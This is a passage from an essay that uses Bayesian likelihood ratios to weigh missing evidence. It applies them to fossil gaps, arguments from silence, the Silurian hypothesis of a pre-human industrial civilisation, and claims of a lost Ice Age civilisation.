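Stephens's argument establishes only the direction of the evidence. To work out its strength we need the detection probability, which is the chance that the searches made so far would have found a trace if the civilisation had existed. Call it *d*. If the civilisation existed, the chance of finding nothing is 1 − *d*. If it never existed, and we assume for now that nobody mistakes anything else for a trace, the chance of finding nothing is 1. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore

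$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid H)}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{1-d}{1} = 1-d$$

The table shows how a null result changes the beliefs of two people, one who began with even odds that the civilisation existed and one who was already 90% sure that it did.

| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 49.7% | 89.9% |
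| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 31.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.3% |

If a search has a detection probability of 0.01, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false but harmless, because finding nothing only lowers a hypothesis's probability from 50% to 49.7%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the detection probability is 0.95, relying on the saying would be a serious mistake. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the example of looking for your keys on a bookshelf and seeing only books. You conclude that the keys aren't there because you would almost certainly have seen them if they were. The paper compares this to the search for Vulcan, a planet that some astronomers had proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers kept looking, found nothing, and concluded that it did not exist.

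Researchers can easily overestimate *d*. Palaeontologists knew of no fossils of the coelacanth, a large fish, from after the Cretaceous, so they believed it had died out then. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa. Coelacanths had survived for tens of millions of years after the last known fossils, so the missing fossils were much weaker evidence of extinction than palaeontologists had thought.

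One reason for such mistakes is that a search succeeds only if the civilisation made something durable, some of it survived, researchers look in the right place, and they recognise what they find. Suppose the chances of these are 90%, 50%, 20% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability of detection is then only about 8%, and finding nothing would lower a 50% probability that the civilisation existed to about 48%. Excellent excavators can't make up for a low chance that anything survived. Archaeologists often have an advantage, as Efraim Wallach points out, because settlements leave many durable objects that are easy to tell from their surroundings.

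Searches also produce false alarms, usually because of a confounder, meaning a process other than the one sought that produces the same signal. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm when the civilisation never existed, the likelihood ratios become

$$\text{find: } \frac{d}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{null result: } \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Suppose the probability of a find is 0.5 if the civilisation is real (*d*) and 0.01 if it is not (*f*). A find then multiplies the odds that the civilisation is real by 50, while a null result roughly halves them. If *f* rises to 0.4, a find multiplies the odds by only 1.25 and a null result by 0.83. Both results are therefore weak evidence when natural processes can easily produce a false positive.

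Several weak null results can add up to a strong one. If five searches each have a detection probability of 0.5, and they are independent, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing in all five is

$$0.5^5 = \frac{1}{32}$$

which would lower even odds to about 3%. But searches for a vanished civilisation are unlikely to be independent, because the same event could have destroyed the traces that all of them were looking for.

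Suppose there is a 20% chance that some catastrophe wiped out every trace. If it didn't, each search has a 62.5% chance of success, so that the overall chance for any one search is still 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio of five failures is now

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.375^5 \approx 0.206$$

or about one fifth instead of one thirty-second. Even odds fall to 17%. A thousand more searches of the same kind would hardly help, because the ratio can never fall below 0.2. Researchers could make more progress by looking for a kind of trace that the catastrophe would have spared, or by finding out whether it happened. Bell did something like this when he argued that several different signs of the sea were missing and that glaciers could not have removed them all.

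### Missing fossils

In 2009 Sober applied this kind of reasoning to the common objection that some of the intermediate forms implied by evolution have never been found. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, some animals must once have been intermediate in form between them. Sober replied that finding such an intermediate is strong evidence for common ancestry, whereas failing to find one is usually only weak evidence against it.

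Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that an intermediate certainly existed if the two species share an ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that if it existed, palaeontologists had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of it, whichever hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio of a find is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 10$$

while the likelihood ratio of a failure is

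$$\frac{1 - 0.01}{1 - 0.001} \approx 0.991$$

Finding a fossil multiplies the odds of common ancestry by ten, and failing to find one lowers them by less than 1%. The 1% chance of finding a fossil cancels out of the first calculation but not the second. If that chance were 90%, a find would still multiply the odds by ten, but a failure would multiply them by 0.11, and the gap in the fossil record would be a serious problem for common ancestry. Sober accepts that the saying is strictly false, but writes that when evidence makes only a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

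Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, also accepts common ancestry but thinks that Sober's defence of it fails. One of Nunley's objections is that Sober does not address the most serious challenge from the fossil record, especially to the view that evolution is gradual. The example above is incomplete because it covers only one gap. With the same numbers, 500 independent gaps would reduce the odds of common ancestry about ninetyfold. But a single find would offset about 250 of them, and palaeontologists have found many intermediates. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* likewise dismisses complaints about gaps where there are already many finds but takes them seriously where there are none. There are no finds for unobserved civilisations, so their defenders can't use the evolutionist's answer unless they can also show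 that *d* is low.

Strevens accepts the mathematics, but statisticians have printed the saying on T-shirts, and he doubts they would wear it if they knew it was false. He suggests they mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective evidence he means evidence whose likelihood ratio scientists can agree on, which he allows is a matter of degree.

Suppose an expedition is looking for fossils of an intermediate animal. If it finds one, everyone will agree that the animal existed, even if they disagree about how likely the find was, because there would be no fossil otherwise. If it finds nothing, they need to know *d*, the probability that it would have found a fossil if the animal had existed. That depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been preserved and much else, so scientists who make different guesses about these things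 will reach different values of *d*. They will agree that the failure counts against the animal's existence, but that does not help much if one thinks that the animal probably never existed and another thinks that the search has barely started.

This would mean that an unsuccessful search could be scientific evidence against a thing's existence only if it covered everywhere the thing could be. Strevens calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and says that he is interpreting the saying, not defending it. It does seem too extreme, since people can agree that a null result is strong without agreeing on *d* exactly. If one archaeologist puts it at 0.9 and another at 0.99, both should cut the odds at least tenfold.

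Researchers can also measure parts of *d*. Archaeologists could bury replica tools in a field and count how many a survey team finds. This test would make the last steps of the calculation more objective, but it would not show how many tools people originally left there or how many survived. Strevens's worry is therefore most serious for hypotheses about the very distant past, where survival is most uncertain. Brewer argues that scientists should sometimes treat even these weak absences as evidence, because doing so encourages them to investigate what would have survived.

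### "I would have heard by now"

Most people who reject the idea of a lost civilisation have never searched for one. They rely on archaeologists to search and on journalists to report any important finds. Their reasoning is a form of argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks often list this as a fallacy. Walton, in *Arguments from ignorance*, discusses its abuse in the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings, but also finds many everyday cases where it is reasonable.

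According to Walton, the reasonable cases depend on the further premise that if the claim were true, I would have evidence of it. In one of his examples, a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield among the stops for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle. You can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. Philosophers call a body of information like this "epistemically closed". Stephens points out that in many cases Walton's premise is true only with some probability, which brings us back to *d*.

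Sanford Goldberg's chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) examines the version of this premise that concerns news. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his five conditions for such reasoning. Suppose a friend says that archaeologists dug up a 20,000-year-old city last month. You can reasonably doubt it if you rely on news organisations for such stories, they would reliably find out and report it, they have had enough time to do so, they have reported nothing, and you would have noticed if they had. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source covers a subject well enough, lacking sufficient evidence to believe a claim can itself be sufficient evidence to believe it is false.

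The conditions can fail without your realising it. If you read only websites that ignore archaeology, you would hear nothing about the city even if it were real. Someone who thinks archaeologists suppress awkward finds will say that the second condition fails, but that accusation needs its own support.

Even when all five conditions hold, you can conclude only that nobody has announced a discovery. Your lack of news is evidence that no such city ever existed only if archaeologists would probably have found it. The overall chance of detection is the chance that they would find the city multiplied by the chance that you would hear about it. If those chances are 10% and 99%, the overall chance is 9.9%, and better news coverage could raise it only to 10%.

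Historians face a similar problem with arguments from silence, in which they infer that an event did not happen because a document does not mention it. Such an argument works only if the writer probably knew of the event, would have recorded it, and wrote something that has survived. William Wright's Egyptian inscriptions fail the first two conditions for Hebron, because they covered only the places that the armies reached. A writer may also keep quiet because the truth is embarrassing and lying is risky, in which case silence can be more probable if the event happened than if it did not.

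Historians disagree about how much arguments from silence can establish. According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, John Lange concluded that they can suggest an answer but never settle the question, and that people who know the evidence have to judge each one on its own merits. The philosopher Timothy McGrew, who analyses them with Bayes' theorem, is more sceptical. He thinks that a common cognitive bias makes them seem stronger than they are, and that they should have very little influence unless they meet a demanding standard. His caution applies more to documents than to ruins, since a chronicler could choose not to mention a city whose inhabitants inevitably left rubbish behind.

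### How people judge these arguments

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) reports two psychology experiments at Cardiff University that tested whether people's judgements follow the same pattern as the probabilities. The researchers started by observing that "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument, whereas "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be quite a good one.

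A positive result usually deserves more confidence than a negative one, because many tests miss real effects more often than they report false ones. Suppose half of all drugs are toxic, and a test detects 70% of the toxic ones and clears 95% of the safe ones. A drug that the test flags as toxic is about 93% likely to be toxic, while a drug that it clears is only 76% likely to be safe.

In the first experiment, 73 students and staff read short dialogues about privatising public transport, the dangers of cloning, international environmental law, and whether nature or nurture matters more in learning language. In each dialogue, one character tried to make another more confident of a claim. The researchers varied whether the claim was positive or negative, whether the listener was already "fairly convinced" or only "sort of believed" it, and whether the evidence came from a good source (in the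 transport dialogue, a research body) or a poor one (a television interview with passers-by). Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

Source quality made by far the largest difference, with average ratings of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The listener's earlier opinion mattered least, with averages of 4.47 for the more convinced listener and 4.32 for the less convinced one. All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction that Bayes' theorem predicts. But in the negative version of the transport dialogue, a character argued that privatisation was *not* beneficial, which is different from searching for benefits and finding none. The experiment is therefore better evidence about trust in sources than about failed searches.

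The second experiment is more relevant, because Hahn and colleagues varied how complete the source was likely to be. In their example, you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she answers that he hasn't said he isn't. This means nothing if nobody has replied to her invitation yet, but if everyone has, Smith must be coming.

In one experiment, 72 undergraduates received arguments about whether a library book was on the shelf, based on a catalogue; whether a train stopped at a station, based on a timetable; whether a hospital had carried out a routine procedure, based on medical notes; and whether two countries had a secret treaty, based on a newspaper archive. Each argument took one of four forms. In the library case, the catalogue might list the book as present, list it as absent, not list it as present, or not list it as absent. Each student saw one form for each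 topic.

Arguments from a source's silence were always less convincing than a positive statement, but how much less depended on the topic. The students did not reject even arguments structured like the one about ghosts, which infer that something is so because a source doesn't deny it, and rated them 3.36 out of 10 on average. In the library case these arguments scored 6.16, well above the 4.0 for concluding that a book was missing because the catalogue didn't say it was there. For the secret treaty, the two kinds of argument did not differ significantly. People evidently consider what a source would have mentioned as well as the form of the argument. The experiment does not show that they would estimate *d* correctly for a search of the seabed, which they know much less about than libraries.

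Some philosophers say that the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them is bad because the speaker is trying to shift the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument as weak without explaining why. If the lack of a disproof were good evidence for ghosts, the speaker would have met the burden, not shifted it. They think the argument fails because we have little ability to detect ghosts and good reason to doubt them in the first place. Believing in an Ice Age civilisation because nobody has disproved it is the same mistake as believing in Russell's teapot for that reason.

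## What would an industrial civilisation millions of years old have left behind?

For a civilisation that disappeared millions of years ago, much of the uncertainty about the detection probability *d* comes from not knowing how long its traces would last. Schmidt and Frank's paper on the Silurian hypothesis is mainly an attempt to work this out. The CNN journalist Paddison reports in *If another advanced civilization lived on Earth before us, would we know?* that the work began with a conversation in 2017. Frank, an astrophysicist, had come to ask Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, whether alien civilisations would change their climates. When Frank mentioned that Earth had had no other civilisations, Schmidt asked how he knew that.

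Schmidt and Frank consider the period from about 400 million to 4 million years ago. They leave out societies that never developed industry, however well organised, and probably any species that lived entirely in the sea.

### Missing bones and machines

The oldest surviving large land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Erosion has removed older surfaces or sediment has buried them, and geologists can see the buried ones only where a cliff, mine or drill hole exposes them. The sea floor holds no record of the earliest part of the period because plate tectonics has recycled its older parts, and the oldest remaining ocean sediment dates from about 170 million years ago.

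Human cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine rocks of the right age across a far smaller fraction. Wright estimates that weathering destroys most exposed rock and metal within centuries or millennia, and that even the Great Pyramids might last only tens of thousands of years. Complex machines are rare finds even from recent times. The Antikythera Mechanism, a Greek device from about 205 BC, is the only known object of its kind from before the Renaissance.

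Bones would probably be missing too. Dinosaurs lived for about 180 million years, but palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons. Schmidt, in Scientific American's *Could an Industrial Prehuman Civilization Have Existed on Earth before Ours?*, puts the rate at roughly one dinosaur fossil for every 10,000 years. At that rate, a period as long as the 300 years of human industry would leave an average of 0.03 fossils from all species combined. Even a complete skeleton might not show whether its species was industrial, because nobody can reliably measure intelligence from bones.

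An industrial species' ancestors might be easier to find than the species itself, since they would have lived over a much longer period. Schmidt and Frank suggest that palaeontologists could look for signs of large brains or complex social behaviour. Such a find would make the hypothesis more plausible, but it wouldn't show that the animal's descendants built anything.

### Chemical traces

Schmidt and Frank therefore concentrate on chemical changes that would spread worldwide, using human industry as their model. Since the mid-eighteenth century, humans have released more than half a trillion tons of carbon from coal, oil and gas. These fuels come from living things, which contain relatively little carbon-13, the heavier of the two stable forms of carbon. Burning them has lowered the proportion of carbon-13 in the air and the surface ocean by about one part in a thousand, and the shells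 of sea creatures preserve the change.

Fertiliser alters the balance of nitrogen isotopes in a similar way. Industry also releases lead, chromium, gold, rare earths and several other metals faster than natural sources do, so their concentrations in coastal sediment should rise.

Some synthetic molecules would be more distinctive because they have no natural source, but nobody knows how long most of them last. Polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of industrial pollutants, survive for hundreds of years in river sediment, far short of the millions in question. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) adds PFAS, the "forever chemicals", to the list of things to look for.

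Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms. Living things usually make only one, whereas most industrial processes make both, so a mixture of the two is another clue to past industry. Vidal and colleagues warn that this clue would still be ambiguous, because natural processes can also produce such mixtures.

Sunlight does most of the damage to plastic, so pieces that sink into dark mud on the sea floor decay much more slowly. Schmidt and Frank thought in 2018 that plastic had a high potential to last for a very long time, but said that its ultimate fate was unclear, and it remains so. In November 2026, *如果恐龙发展出了工业文明，我们怎么知道？*, from the Chinese science outlet 果壳, reported no direct evidence that anyone could reliably identify plastic after millions of years in sediment. It suggested that geologists might instead find a layer of organic carbon with a puzzling mix of molecular sizes and not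 suspect that a civilisation had produced it. Plastic has reached the sea in large amounts only since about 1950, so scientists have to extrapolate from decades to millions of years. Some natural fats and steroids survive that long, which suggests that polyethylene might too but doesn't show that it would.

The fate of radioactive elements is easier to predict. After a time *t*, the fraction of an isotope that remains is

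$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T}$$

where *T* is its half-life. Schmidt and Frank identify two isotopes that might last long enough, plutonium-244 (with a half-life of 80.8 million years) and curium-247 (15 million years). After 56 million years, about 62% of the plutonium and 7.5% of the curium would remain. After 400 million years, about 3% of the plutonium would be left, but only about one curium atom in 100 million. Plutonium-244 has no known natural source except exploding stars, and very little of it reaches Earth from space. However, a civilisation would have had to scatter a lot of it, for example in a nuclear war.

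Unusual isotope ratios can also have natural causes. In 1972, scientists found that uranium ore from Oklo, in Gabon, contained unusually little uranium-235, as spent reactor fuel does. They concluded that a natural nuclear reactor had formed there about two billion years ago, when uranium still contained enough uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction in wet rock. The physicist Paul Davies has pointed out that a much younger reactor would be harder to explain naturally.

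Traces of present-day industry are widespread. Eco News' *Global evidence reveals the scale of humanity’s imprint in Earth’s geology* (2026) describes a review of 12 sites on five continents that found markers such as nuclear fallout and the by-products of burning fossil fuels in lake mud, ice, coral and caves. But even these fresh traces don't appear everywhere, and some were too weak to detect in an Italian cave. Over millions of years the ice will melt and most of the fallout will decay, so the clarity of the record today is a poor guide to how it will look then.

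### The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum

About 56 million years ago, in an episode geologists call the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a huge amount of carbon entered the air and oceans and the planet warmed quickly. Schmidt and Frank find that almost all the known changes from this episode are similar in size and direction to those they expect human industry to leave.

| | Human industry (as of 2018) | Thermal maximum |
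|---|---|---|
| Fall in carbon-13 | About 1 part per thousand | More than 3 parts per thousand |
| Warming | About 1°C | 5 to 7°C |
| Time over which the carbon was released | About 300 years | Perhaps less than 5,000 years |
| Metals that increased | Lead, chromium, gold, rare earths and others | Vanadium, zinc, molybdenum, chromium |
| Effects on life | Extinctions; rats, mice and cats spread | Extinctions on the sea floor; mammals spread in North America |

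The event has a plausible natural explanation. Magma in the North Atlantic may have pushed into sediment rich in organic matter and heated it, releasing carbon dioxide or methane. Since that carbon also came from living things, it would have lowered the proportion of carbon-13, as burning coal does.

The speed of a past change may not show whether its cause was industrial or natural. Geologists often estimate how long an event lasted by assuming that sediment built up at a steady rate, which is least reliable when the climate is changing. Burrowing animals also mix the layers. A release that took 300 years could therefore look much like one that took 3,000. Centauri Dreams' *Civilization Before Homo Sapiens?* (2018) comments that none of the past spikes is "spiky enough" to fit an industrial civilisation, but Schmidt and Frank are more cautious, and these dating problems support their caution.

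Schmidt and Frank therefore face a dilemma. Plastics and synthetic pollutants would be good evidence of an industry like ours, but another species might never have invented them. Almost any industry would need a lot of energy, and fossil fuels are a convenient source, but volcanic activity can produce the same carbon signal as burning them. A species might even have relied on solar, water or geothermal power and left hardly any carbon signal.

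"The Silurian Hypothesis" (Schmidt and Frank, 2018) suggests looking for several traces that no single natural cause would produce together. Warming, a fall in carbon-13 and a rise in metals don't meet this test, because one volcanic episode could cause all three. Finding a molecule that doesn't occur naturally in the same layer would be much more persuasive.

The likelihood ratio shows why Schmidt and Frank leave the burden of proof on whoever proposes a civilisation, even when a carbon spike has no other explanation. They list more than a dozen abrupt events in the geological record, so even without a civilisation we should expect at least one spike that nobody can fully explain. Suppose the chance of finding one is 90% without a civilisation and 100% with a coal-burning one. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so finding an unexplained spike would barely raise the probability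 of a civilisation. Frank told the University of Rochester that he and Schmidt had "not seen any evidence of another industrial civilization".

### Which civilisations would we have noticed?

If false alarms are negligible, the likelihood ratio of a null result is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the probability of detecting the civilisation if it existed. Schmidt and Frank don't calculate *d*, but their account shows that it varies greatly between kinds of civilisation.

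How long the industry lasted makes a large difference. Deep-sea mud builds up at a few centimetres per thousand years. At 3 centimetres, 300 years of industry would fill a layer less than 1 centimetre thick. Suppose that geologists test a core of sediment at one point every 50 centimetres. They would have about a 2% chance of hitting that layer. If they tested 50 cores from different places, the chance of hitting it at least once would be

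$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

An industry that lasted 100,000 years would fill 3 metres, and they could hardly miss it in a single core. But they would still have to test for the right substance and realise what it meant. (A society that lasted so long might also have polluted less.)

A carbon spike is easier to find because it outlasts the industry that caused it. The thermal maximum lasted 100,000 to 200,000 years, even though most of the carbon may have arrived in the first 5,000. If the record for a given date shows no spike, that is good evidence that nobody was burning coal on a huge scale then. It is weaker evidence against a civilisation that stopped after burning as much as humans have so far, because the deep ocean would have diluted the change.

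This evidence is more useful for working out when a coal-burning civilisation could have lived than whether there was one. Such a civilisation would have left its own spike, which geologists might now attribute to volcanoes. To argue that no coal-burning civilisation existed at any date, geologists need convincing natural explanations for the spikes they have found.

Geologists could have measured metals left by an ancient industry without recognising their source. They have measured metals in many old sediments, and have searched the layers from several abrupt events for iridium and other signs of an asteroid impact. They might have noticed something very strange, but they would probably have put a moderate rise in chromium down to erosion or volcanic activity.

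Nuclear traces have fewer natural causes, and Oklo shows that scientists can recognise an anomaly in uranium ore after two billion years. But they would find a civilisation's nuclear waste this way only if it was left somewhere that people now mine. Fallout from a nuclear war would have spread more widely. Scientists have looked for plutonium-244 on Earth, with mixed results, but they were looking for atoms left over from the formation of the Solar System and did not test sediment layer by layer for fallout.

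Even if ancient plastic survives, the chance that someone has already found it is very small. Paddison reports that nobody appears to have taken up Schmidt and Frank's call for a deeper investigation.

The values of *d* in this table are rough guesses, meant only to show how much the cases differ.

| Civilisation | Most useful trace | *d* | Likelihood ratio of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As polluting as ours, for 100,000 years | Metals and carbon through metres of sediment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
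| Burned coal on a huge scale at a date with no carbon spike | Carbon isotopes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Used nuclear power or fought a nuclear war | Uranium isotopes, plutonium-244 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Burned coal during a known carbon spike | Unusual metals | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ran on solar or water power for 300 years | Plastics and synthetic molecules | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Left only objects and bones | Objects and bones | 0.001 | 0.999 |

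On these guesses, the lack of traces is strong evidence against only the first two. Someone who gave the solar-powered civilisation a one in a thousand chance of having existed should give it almost exactly the same chance after learning that nobody has found it. Its existence is then unlikely almost entirely because its prior probability was low.

### Have Schmidt and Frank underestimated the traces?

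The geologist Jan Zalasiewicz would put most of these values much higher. He told Paddison that Schmidt and Frank underestimate both how much humans have changed the planet and how well fossilisation works. He can't rule out "Jurassic ammonites that could compose poetry", but is comfortable ruling out an earlier civilisation that built, smelted and threw things away as modern humans do. He also co-wrote *Discarded*, a 2025 book about the fossils that human technology will leave.

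In 2018 Zalasiewicz told Scientific American that the chance of any great city surviving after tens of millions of years was vanishingly low. The two statements are compatible, since a city's rubbish can survive even if the city doesn't. He explained that sinking land tends to preserve what stands on it while rising land erodes, so New Orleans is more likely than San Francisco to enter the rock record.

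His objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with dinosaurs, which is that an industrial species makes far more objects than it leaves skeletons. If it makes *N* durable objects, and each independently has a chance *p* of surviving and being found and recognised, then

$$d = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With a trillion objects and a one in a trillion chance for each, *d* is about 63%. If the chance is one in a quadrillion, *d* is 0.1%. Nobody knows *p* well enough to choose between these figures, and the objects' fates aren't independent, since a whole landfill may erode at once. Still, Zalasiewicz has a strong case against a worldwide throwaway society in the more recent part of the period, from which more rock survives. His case is much weaker against a small industry or a very early one.

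Wright also thinks a species with an effect like ours would probably have stood out in the geological record of the past few hundred million years. But that record still has gaps. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Reveal Why Earth's Biggest Prehistoric Discoveries May Be Hiding* (2026) describes an analysis of 540 million years of fossil data that identified regions palaeontologists have explored too little.

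A fossil record can be good enough to show which groups of animals lived for millions of years and still miss an industry that lasted for 300 years. The sceptic Dunning (2026) therefore goes too far in *Unearthing Ancient Advanced Civilizations* when he argues that the record since the Cambrian explosion, when complex animals spread about 540 million years ago, is thorough enough to rule out another civilisation. He also includes technetium-99 among the isotopes he expects to remain detectable for hundreds of millions of years, but its half-life is only about 211,000 years.

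Dunning's argument is stronger for the time before the Cambrian. Fossils from that period show simple life developing gradually, with no sign of an industrial species or of the complex animals from which one might have evolved. Wright suggests that complex life could have arisen earlier and then died out in a catastrophe that only single-celled organisms survived. That would explain the missing ancestors, but there is no independent evidence that it happened.

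### Looking beyond Earth

If an earlier species travelled in space, its traces might have lasted better away from Earth. Wright argues that anyone who finds an ancient artefact in the Solar System should consider whether its makers came from Earth, Venus or Mars. Those planets are at least 100,000 times closer than the nearest star beyond the Sun, and Earth certainly has complex life. Vidal and colleagues note that it would be hard to tell a local artefact from one that visitors had brought, although its isotopes might help.

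Volcanic activity may have resurfaced Venus and destroyed any remains of a civilisation there. Mars has a much older surface than Earth, but wind and dust would wear down anything exposed, so Wright expects the best-preserved remains to be underground. On the Moon and the asteroids, small impacts would eventually destroy objects on the surface, though buried structures might survive. Objects drifting in the inner Solar System would tend to collide with something or leave their orbits, so the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, is a more promising place to look.

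*Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026) proposes looking for artificial structures on rocky bodies from above, using what archaeologists know about how human earthworks survive. It describes such searches as underexplored. They could find large structures that are still visible but would miss the buried ones, which Wright thinks are most likely to last.

Wright told Scientific American that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is roughly true of buried structures on the Moon or Mars, because hardly anyone has looked for them. It is much less true of a worldwide, heavily polluting industry on Earth in the past few hundred million years, which Wright himself says geologists would probably have noticed.

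## Why do archaeologists count missing traces against a lost Ice Age civilisation?

A civilisation that ended about 12,800 years ago would be hundreds of times younger than the most recent one Schmidt and Frank considered. Plate tectonics has not had time to recycle the land it occupied, and archaeologists regularly find stone tools and animal bones that are much older. They are therefore much better able than geologists studying the deep past to estimate what should have survived.

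Graham Hancock suggests that a civilisation arose during the Ice Age and that its survivors taught everyone else. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he points out that people with skeletons like ours, and apparently brains like ours, lived in Morocco about 310,000 years ago, yet the first signs of civilisation that archaeologists recognise come after the Younger Dryas. He asks, "Why did it take so long?" and suggests that it didn't. He credits the Ice Age civilisation mainly with astronomy and the ability to sail and map the oceans, not with computers or aircraft.

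A worldwide change in climate could also explain why people in several parts of the world took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, without any contact between them. The Ice Age was mostly colder and drier than today, and its climate could change abruptly, which would have made farming unreliable. People in these regions began farming after the climate settled. This explanation would answer Hancock's complaint that the mainstream view treats the timing as a coincidence.

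Hancock argues that archaeologists can't rule out a lost Ice Age civilisation until they have properly searched the places where they have hardly looked. These include the Sahara, the Amazon rainforest, and the coasts that the sea has covered since the Ice Age, when it was up to 120 metres lower. Whether archaeologists can still call the civilisation improbable depends on what traces it should have left in the places they have already searched.

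### What a settlement leaves behind

Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, asked why archaeologists draw conclusions from missing evidence so freely when most other scientists distrust the practice. His answer is that people leave behind many distinctive objects, and many of these survive for as long as archaeologists need them to. He cites an estimate that each person in the Stone Age made between 10 and 100 stone tools a year, along with many waste flakes. At the lower rate, a village of 100 people would make 25,000 tools in 25 years. A survey in the central Sahara, one of the regions Hancock considers neglected, found an average of 75 artefacts per square metre.

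Archaeologists have used missing evidence to settle some large questions. Gordon Childe's once popular theory that farming began in Egypt failed because nobody could show that farmers lived in the Nile Valley before about 5500 BC.

One of Wallach's examples is Et-Tell, a mound in Palestine that scholars generally identified as Ai, a city that Joshua's army destroys in the Bible. When Judith Marquet-Krause excavated it in the early 1930s, she found remains from earlier and later periods, but almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, when the conquest was supposed to have happened. This gap convinced many scholars that the story was untrue. Thirty years later Joseph Callaway excavated more of the mound and got the same result. He also tested several other possible locations for Ai and concluded that nobody had lived at any of them in the right period.

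Most archaeologists were unconvinced by the argument, open to defenders of the story, that erosion had removed every Bronze Age trace. According to Wallach, archaeologists usually expect anyone who rejects an argument from absence to show that something unusual happened at the site. Historians often place the burden instead on whoever argues that an event didn't happen because a document doesn't mention it. Both rules make sense as evidential burdens because documents omit events much more often than settlements leave no remains.

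Wallach adapts Sober's model of missing fossils to show how strong the archaeologists' evidence is. Let *α* be the chance that an excavation finds a trace from the right period if the site contains one. Let *q* be the chance that the site contains a stray object from that period even though nobody lived there then. If people did live there for a generation or more, Wallach assumes that they certainly left traces. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is then

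$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{inhabited})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{uninhabited})} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha q}$$

For an excavation, Wallach uses the illustrative values *α* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1. The ratio is then 0.2/0.92, or about 0.22, so finding nothing divides the odds that people lived there by 4.6. If archaeologists only walk the surface once looking for objects, *α* might be 0.2, and finding nothing then divides the odds by only about 1.2.

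Strevens worried that scientists can't agree on the detection probability when a search fails. Wallach replies that they can come close to agreeing when the search is a systematic excavation of a settlement, because they have few plausible ways to explain away finding nothing.

The model also explains why archaeologists sometimes disregard a find. Marquet-Krause reported a few pieces of pottery at Et-Tell that might have been Middle Bronze Age, and another archaeologist reported a single Late Bronze Age piece. Later researchers dismissed them as strays. If *q* is as high as 0.5, and *α* is still 0.8, finding a trace only doubles the odds that people lived there, while finding nothing divides them by three. Disregarding such finds is reasonable, but the more finds archaeologists demand before they accept that people lived somewhere, the more likely they are to miss a real settlement. Hancock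 could fairly ask how many strange objects archaeologists would need to find before they took them as evidence.

### The debate on *The Joe Rogan Experience*

Archaeologists had long ignored Hancock's calls for a debate because they didn't want to give his ideas credibility. Times Higher Education's *Archaeology v Graham Hancock* (2023) reported that he had accepted a debate offer from Flint Dibble, a Cardiff University archaeologist who thought the success of *Ancient Apocalypse* had made Hancock impossible to ignore. They debated on Joe Rogan's podcast on 16 April 2024. Much of Dibble's case was that an advanced civilisation would have left traces far from its cities.

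Domesticated crops are one trace we would expect a lost farming civilisation to leave. Wild wheat scatters its grains when it ripens. When people harvest and resow it, they favour the few plants that hold on to their grain, and over many generations these come to make up most of the crop. Archaeologists can tell the two kinds apart in charred remains, because threshing leaves a rough scar where a wild ear would have broken cleanly. In the Near East, the share of domesticated wheat rises gradually over more than a thousand years after the Ice Age, as we should expect if local people domesticated it themselves. If survivors of a farming civilisation had brought their own wheat, it should appear suddenly.

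A lost civilisation's crops could have gone wild after the catastrophe, as some cultivated rice has. Its weedy descendants can scatter their seeds again, but their genes still show where they came from. People may also have experimented with farming earlier than archaeologists used to think. Some researchers believe that the inhabitants of Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee, grew small amounts of cereal about 23,000 years ago. But they lived in huts made of branches, and the survival of those huts and of thousands of seeds shows how much an excavation can recover from the Ice Age.

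Pollen can reveal farming even where nobody has found a farm. It settles in lakes and bogs year after year, so a core of their mud records which plants grew nearby. When farmers clear a forest, the amount of tree pollen falls and the amount from grasses and weeds rises. Wheat pollen doesn't travel far, so a core could miss a few fields, but it would be less likely to miss enough farmland to feed a city. The absence of these changes counts against a lost civilisation only in regions where researchers have taken cores that cover the right period, and the argument is weakest for plains now under the sea.

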